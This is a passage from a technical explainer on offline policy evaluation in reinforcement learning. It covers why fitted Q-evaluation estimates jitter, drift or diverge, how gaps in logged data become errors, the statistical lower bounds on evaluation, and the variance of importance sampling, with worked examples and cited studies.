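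Because the estimate keeps moving during training, the reported value depends on when the analyst stops. Picking the highest estimate would bias the result upwards. If the estimates at ten checkpoints vary independently and normally around the same mean, the highest is on average 1.5 standard deviations above that mean. With 100 checkpoints, it is 2.5 standard deviations above. Choosing the stopping point in advance avoids this bias.

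### Why averaging over initial states leaves the jitter in place

The plotted estimate is an average, often over thousands of initial states. If the states' errors were independent, averaging over 10,000 states would make the error 100 times smaller. But the states share the network's parameters, so one gradient step moves many of their values together. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses "churn" for the changes that a minibatch update causes in the network's outputs for states outside the batch.

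The two-state example is an extreme case. If a noisy step raises $\theta$ by 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.1 for every patient in state 1 and by 0.2 for every patient in state 2. The average over a million patients therefore rises by between 0.1 and 0.2.

More generally, if the errors at $m$ initial states each have standard deviation $\sigma$ and every pair has correlation $c$, their average has standard deviation

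$$\sigma\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{m}}.$$

With $c=0.3$, this never falls below $0.55\sigma$, however many initial states the log contains.

### Slow drift and smooth curves that are wrong

A steady drift can mean that FQE has not finished. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step forever and the discount factor is 0.99, so its true value is 100. Starting from zero, FQE with perfect regressions reaches 33 after 40 rounds and 63 after 100. Each round closes only 1% of the remaining gap, so a short stretch of the curve can look flat.

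Many gradient steps or epochs (passes through the data) can amount to only a few rounds. *DT²* trains FQE for 200 epochs and refreshes the target network every five, which gives 40 rounds. That is enough for episodes of up to 40 steps if each regression is accurate, but longer episodes may need more. *DT²* also rescales the rewards to have a mean of zero, which can bring the values closer to the network's initial estimates.

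A flat curve shows only that further updates have stopped changing the estimate, which can happen even if the estimate is wrong. In the earlier example where the function class contained only constants, FQE converged smoothly to 5 when the policy value was 9. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a target network does not solve this problem, because freezing the target makes the updates steadier but does not change where they converge. That limit is correct only under further conditions such as realizability.

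Theorists have not fully worked out how much target networks improve stability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2023 result that refreshing the target infrequently enough stabilises off-policy learning, even with nonlinear functions. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) notes that this result relies on regularity and conditioning assumptions, and that the usual theory of linear Q-learning does not fully explain the stabilising effect. Such assumptions are necessary because the two-state example diverges even when the program completes every regression before refreshing the target.

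A network can also settle on wrong values because the true Q-function is too jagged to fit. In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025) examined a simulated cart that balances a pole. Even for a policy that always pushes left, the true value jumped between almost identical pole angles, although the simulation was deterministic. Networks trained on samples of such values learned roughly their average. Wissmann and colleagues argue that this problem also affects offline policy evaluation, but they did not measure the error in a policy value. For FQE, some of these local errors may cancel in the average over initial states.

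### Curves from a critic that is still learning

If the plotted number comes from a policy learner's critic, even a perfect critic's curve would move, because the policy is still changing.

Wissmann and colleagues' main experiment shows how abrupt this can be. They trained policies for the cart on 20,000 recorded transitions, replacing the bootstrapped targets with returns computed from the simulator's true equations. Only 28% of the 100 iterations produced a policy that balanced the pole from all 1,000 test positions. In one run, iteration 18 produced a successful policy and iteration 19 a failing one. They then retrained networks on the same saved targets from 100 random seeds, and the resulting policies still performed very differently. Neither training error nor validation error correlated with how well a policy performed.

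The overestimation that Paine and colleagues found in critics also appears in clinical data. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained treatment policies on records of 44,894 stroke patients. Across about 450 training runs, the learning algorithms' own Q-values implied policy values 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. A critic's curve therefore cannot be used in place of an FQE curve, even when it is smooth.

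### Self-excitation

Explosions have a different cause from jitter, which Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) call self-excitation in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*. When a gradient step raises the value at a recorded state-action pair, the network generalises, so the value at the next state, which is part of the target, can rise too. If the target rises by more than the prediction, the gap between them widens and the next step is larger.

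The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly a gradient step at one input changes the network's output at another. For a network $f_\theta$, it is the inner product of the output's gradients at the two inputs:

$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x').$$

Let $x$ be a recorded state-action pair, and let $x^*$ be the next state together with the action used in the target. The TD error is $\delta=r+\gamma f_\theta(x^*)-f_\theta(x)$. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ raises the prediction by $\eta\delta\,k(x,x)$ and the next value by $\eta\delta\,k(x^*,x)$. The new TD error is therefore

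$$\delta_{\text{new}}=\delta\,\big[1+\eta\big(\gamma k(x^*,x)-k(x,x)\big)\big].$$

The error grows when $\gamma k(x^*,x)>k(x,x)$.

Suppose we train only on the transition from state 1 to state 2 in the two-state example. The estimates for these states are $\theta$ and $2\theta$, so $k(x,x)=1$ and $k(x^*,x)=2$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the condition holds because $\gamma k(x^*,x)=1.8$ exceeds $k(x,x)=1$. Starting from $\theta=1$, the target is 1.8 and the error is 0.8. A step of size 0.1 raises $\theta$ to 1.08 but also raises the target to 1.944, so the error grows to 0.864. For the transition from state 2 to itself, $k(x^*,x)$ and $k(x,x)$ are equal, so the error shrinks at any discount factor below 1.

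With many records, each step multiplies the vector of TD errors by $I+\eta A$, where

$$A=\gamma\,G(X^*,X)-G(X,X).$$

Each entry of $G$ is the kernel between two inputs, $X$ contains the recorded pairs, and $X^*$ contains the pairs used in their targets. Yue and colleagues' Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM) is the largest eigenvalue of $A$, and their theory predicts divergence when it is positive. With one record from each state, the two-state example has eigenvalues 0 and $6\gamma-5$, so SEEM is positive exactly when $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6, the same threshold as for full regressions.

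Ordinary neural networks can have large kernel values far from the data. Yue and colleagues examined a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A small change in the output at the point (0.1, 0.2) caused a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4). If the second point were the next state-action pair, any discount factor above 0.22 would satisfy the growth condition. The change is larger at the distant point because such networks become linear far from the data, so a small change in slope has a large effect there. Normalising the activations of each layer reduces this effect.

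Yue and colleagues then tested SEEM on standard simulated-robot tasks, with a three-layer critic and a range of discount factors. They counted a run as divergent if its predictions passed one million. The runs that diverged were the ones with a positive SEEM, and higher discount factors gave higher SEEM values. Within a run, SEEM rose sharply at about the same time as the Q-values. The two matched less closely on some maze tasks. In one run the Q-values rose while the raw SEEM stayed low, and only a version normalised for the kernel's overall size rose sharply.

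### What an explosion looks like

In a linear model the kernel is constant, so a diverging error grows exponentially. In a multi-layer network the kernel grows with the parameters, so the error grows even faster. For a two-layer network under plain gradient descent, the theory of Yue and colleagues predicts that the inverse of the error falls linearly during training and that the error becomes infinite when the inverse reaches zero.

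They tested this on a toy problem because the values on the robot tasks exploded too quickly to track. An agent moved around a plane in eight directions, every reward was zero, and the dataset had 100 state-action pairs. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 predicted a crash at step 605, and the network's outputs became invalid numbers at that step. The fit implies that the size of the error vector was about 4.5 at step 450, 6.7 at step 500 and 13 at step 550, so a curve can look fairly calm 100 steps before it crashes.

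Most practitioners use Adam, an optimiser that limits how far each parameter moves per step by rescaling its gradient. Yue and colleagues show that when a network diverges under Adam, its parameters grow linearly with the number of steps, while its values grow as the number of steps raised to the power of the number of layers. In their robot tasks, the values of three-layer critics grew as the cube of the number of steps, as this predicts.

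Cubic growth is easy to mistake for drift because it has no sudden jump. Between steps 100,000 and 110,000, the estimate would rise by 33%. The difference is clearer on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, where cubic growth approaches a straight line with a slope of three, while an estimate that is still converging flattens out.

### What changes when the target policy is fixed

Yue and colleagues analyze Q-learning, where the target uses the action with the highest current value. Their analysis omits separate target networks and assumes that the chosen actions and the direction of the kernel stabilize during training. Both stabilized in their experiments, but the researchers could not fully explain why. They tested simulated control tasks, not FQE on logs from a clinic or a website.

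A fixed target policy removes part of the problem. If the policy is deterministic, $X^*$ stays the same throughout training. Training also no longer searches for actions that the network overestimates. In the diverging runs of Yue and colleagues, that search pushed actions to the edge of the permitted range.

However, the growth condition contains no maximum over actions. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) finds that off-policy data and nonlinear functions can each destabilise temporal-difference learning, and its analysis covers learning the value of a fixed policy. The divergence on random processes in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* also occurred with a fixed target policy.

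How far the target policy departs from the data matters more. If the policy's actions resemble the recorded ones, $x^*$ and $x$ tend to be close and have similar kernel values, and the discount factor shrinks the error. But if a learning algorithm has already pushed its policy to extreme actions, FQE will use those actions in its targets.

A target network changes the speed of the feedback but does not always stop it. If the kernel stays roughly constant, fully fitting the prediction for a single record to a frozen target multiplies the TD error by $\gamma k(x^*,x)/k(x,x)$ each round. This factor exceeds 1 under the same condition as before. With many records, full regression and single gradient steps can have different divergence thresholds, as Wu and colleagues showed for linear models. Yue and colleagues found in an ablation that gradually updated target networks improved the learned policies'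 scores on reduced datasets, and they attributed the improvement partly to less divergence. A positive SEEM may therefore be a false alarm for an FQE run with a target network.

FQE can also diverge on policies that should be relatively safe to evaluate, such as those trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL). For *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) needed sets of Q-functions to test selection methods, but they avoided generating them with FQE because its training was unstable. They report in a footnote that FQE "often diverges" on CQL policies, based on a preliminary investigation. Another research team had told them it had the same problem.

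This is surprising because CQL penalises high values for actions outside the data. One possible explanation is that the penalty applies to CQL's own critic, while FQE trains a new network without it. The policy may still choose actions that are rare enough in the data to destabilise that network. The footnote gives no failure rate, tasks or settings, so it is a reason to check for divergence but doesn't show how common divergence is.

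Rhee did obtain stable FQE estimates for CQL policies on the stroke data, but chose the strength of the CQL penalty partly because FQE's TD error converged at that setting. Each episode also had only two decisions, which leaves little room for feedback.

### How much do separate runs differ?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how far a single FQE run's estimate moves between checkpoints, but several report how much separate runs differ. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used FQE to evaluate policies that control a robot arm from camera images. On each of four sets of simulated tasks, it evaluated one policy with five random seeds. It compared an image encoder pretrained on other images with one trained from scratch. The table gives the average error relative to the true discounted return, with 95% confidence intervals.

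| Task set | Step limit | True return | Error, pretrained encoder | Error, encoder trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 0.237 | 3.40 ± 0.08% | 9.35 ± 1.88% |
| Object | 280 | 0.166 | 4.56 ± 0.17% | 13.89 ± 4.79% |
| Goal | 300 | 0.246 | 2.34 ± 0.19% | 5.82 ± 1.72% |
| Long | 520 | 0.029 | 5.63 ± 2.71% | 32.09 ± 8.83% |

The spread was largest on the longest tasks, and training the encoder from scratch increased it on every set. Agreement between seeds is weak evidence of accuracy. In the Spatial result, the error was almost the same size in every run, and averaging the runs would not have removed it if the errors were all in the same direction. On a real robot, the average error over three seeds was 7.5 ± 5.0%.

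Differences between runs matter most when the analyst is looking for a small improvement. Rhee ran FQE 15 times per setting, using three seeds on each of five data splits. Under the standard reward, the learned policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0069, with a 95% interval from 0.0001 to 0.014. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.0125 between runs, nearly twice the estimated improvement. If the runs are normally distributed, the learned policy would have done worse than the physicians in about three in ten. This spread reflects both the seeds and the data splits.

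*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) trained 50 policies per setting and fitted a separate FQE model to each for 30,000 steps. The spread of those estimates includes both real differences between the policies and variation from FQE. To isolate the variation from FQE, an analyst has to keep the policy and data fixed and change only the FQE seed.

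*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) trains three FQE models from different starting points for each policy and averages their predictions. If their seed-related errors are independent, averaging cuts the standard deviation of that error by 42%, but it does not reduce any error that all three models share.

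## How do gaps in the data become errors in the estimate?

Suppose again that the two-state clinic's log has no records of treated unstable patients, and that a neural network gives this state-action pair a value of 2 instead of the true 2/3. The rest of the Q-function can still fit the log with zero TD error on every recorded transition. Waiting with a stable patient is then worth 2, and the other two recorded pairs are worth 1, which is a reward of 0 plus half of the next state's value of 2. The estimated policy value is 2, but the true value is 1.

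### An exact formula for the error

Let $f$ be any candidate Q-function and $J_f(\pi)$ the policy value it implies, which is the average of $f(s_0,\pi)$ over the initial states. Averaging $f$ over the target policy's occupancy, split as before into the initial states and the later steps, gives

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[f(s,a)]=(1-\gamma)\,J_f(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[f(s',\pi)].$$

The average reward under the occupancy is $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$. Moving the last term to the left and subtracting the average reward from both sides leaves the average Bellman error on the left and $(1-\gamma)$ times the estimation error on the right:

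$$J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big[f-\mathcal T^\pi f\big].$$

Jiang and Xie call this identity Bellman error telescoping. It holds for every function $f$, whichever method produced it.

In the clinic example, the Bellman error is $2-0.5\cdot2=1$ for treating an unstable patient and zero for every other state-action pair. Treating an unstable patient makes up half of the occupancy, so the average Bellman error is 0.5. Dividing by $1-\gamma=0.5$ gives 1, the error found above.

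Small Bellman errors matter more when the discount factor is high. An average Bellman error of 0.1 produces an error of 0.2 in the value estimate at $\gamma=0.5$, but an error of $0.1/0.01=10$ at $\gamma=0.99$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value at $\gamma=0.99$ is 100, so the estimate is off by a tenth of the possible range.

The identity averages signed errors, so errors of +0.1 and −0.1 on equal shares of the occupancy cancel. A Q-function can therefore be wrong in many states and still give the right policy value.

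### From the log to the policy

Training reduces errors on the log, but the identity averages them over the states and actions that the target policy visits. The density ratio connects the two. Suppose it never exceeds some number $C_\pi$, which theorists call the concentrability coefficient. The mean squared Bellman error under the target policy is then at most $C_\pi$ times the mean square on the log. An average is never larger than a root-mean-square, so

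$$\big|J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\sqrt{C_\pi}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2\big]}.$$

If the root-mean-square Bellman error on the log is 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 1 when the log matches the target policy's occupancy, 2 when $C_\pi=4$, and 10 when $C_\pi=100$. In the clinic with no treated unstable patients, $C_\pi$ is infinite, so the bound is useless.

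Jiang and Xie combine this with a bound on how well a finite log determines the Bellman error. Their result is for a method that minimises an estimate of the Bellman error directly, over a Bellman-complete class of $|\mathcal F|$ functions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the policy value is at most a constant times

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad V_{\max}=\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

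where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $n$ the number of independent transitions. Doubling $C_\pi$ doubles the data needed for the same guarantee. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100, so the same guarantee needs 10,000 times as many records. Even relative to the range of possible values, which is itself ten times as wide, it needs 100 times as many.

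The analysis of FQE is similar, but each function $Q_k$ is fitted to targets from $Q_{k-1}$ and need not be consistent with itself. If FQE starts from zero, its error relative to the value of the first $K$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{d_t^\pi}\big[Q_{K-t}-\mathcal T^\pi Q_{K-t-1}\big],$$

where $d_t^\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions at step $t$. The last regression's errors matter at the initial states, the previous regression's one step later, and so on. The log therefore has to cover each step separately. In the earlier example where state 1 always leads to state 2, a log with 10% of its records from state 1 matches the occupancy exactly at $\gamma=0.9$. But the first step is always in state 1, and there the ratio is 10.

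The largest density ratio can also make coverage look worse than it is. Suppose a rare situation makes up 0.1% of the target policy's occupancy but only 0.001% of the log, while the rest of the log matches the policy closely. Then $C_\pi$ is 100 because of that one situation. Jiang and Xie note that the mean squared density ratio over the log can replace $C_\pi$ in the bound, and in this example it is only about 1.1. Both coefficients depend on the target policy's occupancy, which the analyst generally doesn't know.

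### Covering features instead of states

Density ratios don't account for relationships between different states and actions. A linear model can do better because it uses records at one point to estimate values at others. Suppose a treatment has two features, a constant 1 and the dose $x$, measured relative to the standard dose. Half the records have $x = 1$ and half have $x = -1$, while the target policy always gives the standard dose, $x = 0$. No record contains that dose, so the density ratio is infinite. But if the values lie on a straight line, the value at the standard dose is the average of the values at the two recorded doses.

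With linear features $\phi$ and Bellman completeness, the Bellman error is itself linear in the features. Jiang and Xie show that $C_\pi$ can then be replaced by

$$C_\pi^{\text{avg}}=\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\,\Sigma_{\text{cov}}^{-1}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\phi].$$

In the dose example, $\Sigma_{\text{cov}}$ is the identity matrix, so a policy that always gives dose $x$ has a coefficient of $1+x^2$, which is 1 for the standard dose, 5 for a dose of 2, and 101 for a dose of 10. Extrapolation is possible, but the further it goes, the more data it needs. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves upper and lower error bounds for linear models, including discounted ones, and shows that its bounds are optimal in the worst case for large samples.

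Only the policy's average feature vector matters here. A policy that gives doses of +10 and −10 equally often also has a coefficient of 1, because an error in the slope raises one value and lowers the other by the same amount. The Q-values for the two doses could both be badly wrong. An analyst who needs those individual values must use a stricter coefficient, which compares the spread of features in every direction:

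$$\max_u\frac{u^\top\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\phi\phi^\top]\,u}{u^\top\,\Sigma_{\text{cov}}\,u}.$$

For this policy it is 100.

A simpler condition, which doesn't depend on the target policy, is that the features are bounded and the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{\text{cov}}$ is well above zero. The log then covers every feature direction, and both coefficients are bounded for every policy. This guarantee still relies on Bellman completeness.

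### How FQE accumulates noise

FQE reuses the same log in every round, so it also reuses the same sampling errors. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, worked out what happens to them in a linear model that contains the true Q-function, with parameters $\theta^*$. They call the method fitted Q-iteration, but they hold the policy fixed, so it is FQE. Each round obeys

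$$\theta_k-\theta^*=\gamma L\,(\theta_{k-1}-\theta^*)+e,\qquad L=\hat\Sigma_{\text{cov}}^{-1}\hat\Sigma_{\text{cr}},$$

where the hats mark averages over the finite log. The vector $e$ contains the randomness of the recorded rewards and next states, plus the bias from regularisation, which is a penalty on large parameters. After $K$ rounds,

$$\theta_K-\theta^*=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(\gamma L)^k\,e+(\gamma L)^K(\theta_0-\theta^*).$$

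Each round multiplies all earlier noise by the matrix $\gamma L$ and adds the same $e$ again. A scalar version shows the consequences. Suppose each round adds 0.01 and the initial error is zero. If the factor is 0.9, the total settles at $0.01/(1-0.9)=0.1$. If it is 1.08, as in the diverging two-state example, the total after 100 rounds is

$$0.01\cdot\frac{1.08^{100}-1}{0.08}\approx275.$$

More data help much less when the factor is 1.08 than when it is 0.9. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 100 times as many records would cut the error added each round from 0.01 to 0.001. At a factor of 0.9, the total error then falls to 0.01 and stays there. At 1.08, the total after 100 rounds falls from 275 to 27, but about 30 more rounds bring it back to 275.

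Noise from the log is also worse than noise from random minibatches because it has the same sign every round, so it accumulates. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 would partly cancel, and with a factor of 0.9 their total would have a standard deviation of only 0.023.

Wang and colleagues give two conditions that prevent exponential growth. One is Bellman completeness. The other limits the shift between the recorded state-action pairs and those one step later under the target policy. In every direction, the mean squared feature one step later may be at most $C$ times that on the log, with

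$$C<\frac{1}{\gamma^2}.$$

This allows an excess of 23% at $\gamma=0.9$ but only 2% at $\gamma=0.99$. In the two-state example with equal data, the ratio is $4/2.5=1.6$, an excess of 60%, which is far above both limits.

They also simulated a problem with 100 random features, no randomness in rewards or transitions, and $\gamma=0.99$. The features covered every direction, and the model could represent the true values. FQE's error still grew exponentially, though more slowly with 200 records than with 100.

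### Adding data can make the estimate worse

Worst-case theory doesn't show whether good features avoid this problem in practice. In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested six standard control tasks from OpenAI Gym, which involved balancing a pole, driving a car up a hill, and moving four simulated robots. For each task, they first trained a policy online, with full access to the simulator. They used the final policy as the target policy and took the features from the last hidden layer of its value network. These features should represent the target policy's values well, since the network learned them for that purpose.

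Wang and colleagues kept one million samples from the target policy in every log. They added 0.5, 1 or 2 million samples from random behaviour, or one million from one of four weaker policies. They also chose the regularisation strength that gave the smallest true error, which requires running the target policy.

The table gives their root-mean-square errors for LSTD, the method that solves the linear system directly, averaged over five repetitions.

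| Task | Average true value | Target-policy data only | + 0.5 million random | + 1 million random | + 2 million random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

On Walker2d, the error rose from 4% to 20% of the average value. FQE also generally got worse as the random data increased, whether it used learned or random features.

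FQE made more extreme errors on data from weaker policies. Its error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of the 24 combinations of task and weaker policy, including all four on the Ant robot. In 19 of the 24, the error was larger than the true difference in value between the target policy and the weaker one. On HalfCheetah, the errors were well below that difference for all four policies. On the pole-balancing task, where the average value was 90, the errors from the best of the four policies to the worst were 6.6, over 1,000, 9.2 and 15.1. So the size of the difference between policies did not predict which data would produce a large error.

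The two-state example shows how extra data can make the estimate diverge. When the log matches the occupancy, 10% of its records come from state 1, and each FQE round multiplies the error by 0.92. Doubling the log by adding records only from state 1 raises that state's share to 55% and the factor to 1.11. The error then grows with each round because the added records give more weight to a state that the policy soon leaves.

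LSTD has no rounds over which errors could grow, but its error depends on the same matrix. When the model can represent the true values, the error is $(I-\gamma L)^{-1}e$, which becomes large if an eigenvalue of $\gamma L$ is close to 1.

Poor coverage probably doesn't explain these results. Adding two million other samples to one million from the target policy can at most triple the density ratio, and it also triples $n$, so $C_\pi/n$ in the finite-sample bound is no worse than before. If the features had been Bellman-complete, the guarantee would still have held after adding the data. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that their features approximately represented the target policy's values but did not seem to be Bellman-complete.

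These were linear fits on fixed features, and pre-trained features do not always give large errors. In Deng and colleagues' 2026 robot-arm experiments, FQE with a pre-trained image encoder had average errors of 2% to 6%.

### Limits that apply to every algorithm

No algorithm can avoid FQE's problems under the same assumptions, as Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* They assumed that the Q-function of every policy is linear in known features and that the log covers all $d$ feature directions as evenly as possible. With $H$ decisions per episode, any algorithm can still need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to evaluate a policy to within a constant error.

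The example has $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state at each step. The log contains only ordinary states, but the policy starts in the special one. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the $d/2$ ordinary feature vectors, divided by $\sqrt{d/2}$ to keep its length at 1. By linearity, its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times an ordinary state's value. One of the two actions in an ordinary state leads to the next step's special state, so the value is multiplied again at every step.

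The only informative rewards in the log come at the last step. Each is +1 or −1, and their average is either zero or tiny. With $d=8$, the value doubles at each step, so over 20 steps an average reward of about one millionth becomes a policy value of 1. Distinguishing that average from zero takes on the order of $4^{20}$ samples, or about a trillion. With a single step, ordinary regression would need only a modest number.

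*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives a simpler example in which even infinite data are not enough to estimate the value. State A leads to state B with no reward, and B leads back to itself with an unknown reward $r$ each time. The log contains only the transition from A to B. The single feature is $\gamma$ in A and 1 in B, so the model can represent the true values for every $r$, and the log covers the only feature direction. But nothing in the log depends on $r$, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the value of A could be anything from 0 to 9.

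FQE's training metrics would not reveal this problem. In A, its target is $\gamma\theta_{k-1}$ and its prediction is $\gamma\theta$, so each regression returns the previous parameter. The TD error on the logged data is therefore zero from the start, the training curve is flat, and the final estimate is the initial value the analyst chose. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves further bounds for the discounted setting and recovers this impossibility as a special case.

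Both examples provide coverage only in the weaker, feature-based sense. They leave out states that the target policy visits, so their density ratios are infinite. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that evaluation can require many samples even when density ratios are bounded. In its example, the density ratio is at most 16 for every policy at every step, and the analyst knows that the Q-function is one of only two candidates. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

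The policy's first action leads to a random state from a large intermediate group, but only some members of the group are reachable. The log samples the whole group evenly. Reachable states lead either to X, which pays 1 forever, or to Y, which pays nothing. Unreachable states lead to Z or Y, and the log never shows what Z pays. There are two possible versions of the problem:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
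|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that is reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Records from the group that lead to X, Z and Y | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 |

The policy's value is twice as high in version 2, but the overall frequencies in the log are the same in both versions. To tell the versions apart, the analyst would need several records that involve the same intermediate state, and these are rare when the group is large. The reward in Z is set so that all intermediate states have the same value within a version, so two candidate functions are enough.

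Foster and colleagues call the cause "over-coverage", meaning that the log includes unreachable states. If it contained only reachable states, counting how often they lead to X would answer the question. They also prove a version in which all the data come from running policies, where the required sample size grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

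### What whole trajectories make possible

These three results treat the log as a set of separate transitions. A hospital record usually follows the same patient from start to finish, which adds information. In Foster and colleagues' example, an episode that starts with the policy's first action would show a reachable state and what happened next. They left open whether such data could get around their result in general.

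In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan proved that trajectory data is enough for statistically efficient policy evaluation when the Q-functions of all policies are linear in known features. Their result also requires a fixed number of steps, bounded density ratios for all policies, and known action probabilities for the behaviour policy.

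The method handles states where the choice of action hardly affects the total return. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while another gives 0.5 now and 0.5 later. A single feature can represent the total of 1 for both actions but not their different immediate rewards, so a Bellman update can produce a function outside the function class. The algorithm skips such states by adding up the recorded rewards until the next state where the action matters, and uses an estimated value only there. These longer targets require several consecutive steps from the same episode. A form of Bellman completeness holds when the right states are skipped, and the algorithm does not need to be given those states in advance.

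At skipped states, the method in effect evaluates the behaviour policy's actions instead of the target policy's. If the actions there differ in value by at most $\alpha$, this substitution changes the policy value by at most $H\alpha$ over $H$ steps.

This argument needs more than the assumption that the target policy's Q-functions are linear. Tkachuk and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Jia and colleagues, who showed that under that assumption alone, the required sample size can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the data contain whole trajectories. The table compares the assumptions.

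| Result | Data | Coverage | Q-functions in the class | Samples needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Foster and Kakade | Separate transitions | Features | All policies, linear | Exponential in the horizon |
| Amortila and colleagues | Separate transitions | Features | All policies, linear | No number is enough |
| Foster and colleagues | Separate transitions | Density ratios | All policies | Grows with the number of states |
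| Jia and colleagues | Whole trajectories | Density ratios | Target policy only | Exponential in the horizon |
| Tkachuk and colleagues | Whole trajectories, known behaviour policy | Density ratios | All policies, linear | Polynomial |

The function class in Foster and colleagues' negative result can also be written as a linear model with two features, so the main difference between that result and the positive one is whether the log keeps the steps of each episode together.

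The positive result is still far from practical. For an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the number of trajectories in the guarantee is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$n\approx\frac{C_0^5\,H^7\,d^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C_0$ bounds the density ratios of all policies. With $C_0=2$, ten steps, ten features and an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, this is about 320 billion trajectories. Tkachuk and colleagues also know of no computationally efficient way to run the related algorithm for learning a policy.

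## Would importance weighting or a combined estimator be more reliable?

Importance weighting averages recorded returns instead of fitting a Q-function, so it has no bootstrapped targets that could diverge and no function class that could be too small. However, its variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. The correction in a combined estimator can remove the fitted Q-function's bias, but it adds some of that variance.

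### Reweighting whole trajectories

Trajectory importance sampling multiplies each recorded return by a weight. For an episode of $H$ decisions and a behaviour policy $\pi_b$, the weight is

$$\rho=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The estimate is the average of weight times return over the $n$ episodes in the log.

The probability of an episode $\tau$ is the product of the probabilities of its initial state, its actions and its transitions. Only the action probabilities differ between the two policies, so everything else cancels and the weight equals $\Pr_\pi(\tau)/\Pr_{\pi_b}(\tau)$. With $G(\tau)$ for the return,

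$$\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[\rho\,G]=\sum_\tau \Pr\nolimits_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,G(\tau)=J(\pi).$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased at any sample size, as long as the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. It also doesn't rely on the Markov property, so it applies even when the records show only part of the state, as Jiang and Xie note.

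They illustrate the variance with a problem that has one state and two actions, A and B. Both actions lead back to the same state. The behaviour policy picks between them uniformly at random, and the target policy always picks A. Suppose episodes last ten steps without discounting, and rewards average 1 for A and 0 for B, each with a standard deviation of 1. The target policy's true value is then 10.

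Each episode has a 1/1,024 probability of matching the target policy. Matching episodes get a weight of 1,024, and all others get zero. A log of 1,000 episodes contains about one match on average. With 38% probability it contains none, and the estimate is 0. One match gives an estimate of about 10.2, and two give about 20.5. Over many logs these estimates average 10, but their standard deviation is 10.6. Reducing it to 1 would take about 113,000 episodes. With twenty steps, reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the true value would take about 110 million episodes.

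The direct method only has to estimate the mean reward of each action. About 5,000 of the 10,000 logged decisions are A, so the standard deviation is 0.014 for the estimate of A's mean reward and 0.14 for the estimate of the ten-step value.

If the ratio at each step can be as large as $C$, the weight can reach $C^H$. Jiang and Xie point out that the weight stays bounded when $C$ is about $1+1/H$, since $(1+1/H)^H$ is always below 2.72. But this condition limits the method to target policies very close to the behaviour policy.

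Two standard variants reduce the variance. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions cannot affect it. In the example, this cuts the standard deviation from 10.6 to 2.8. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

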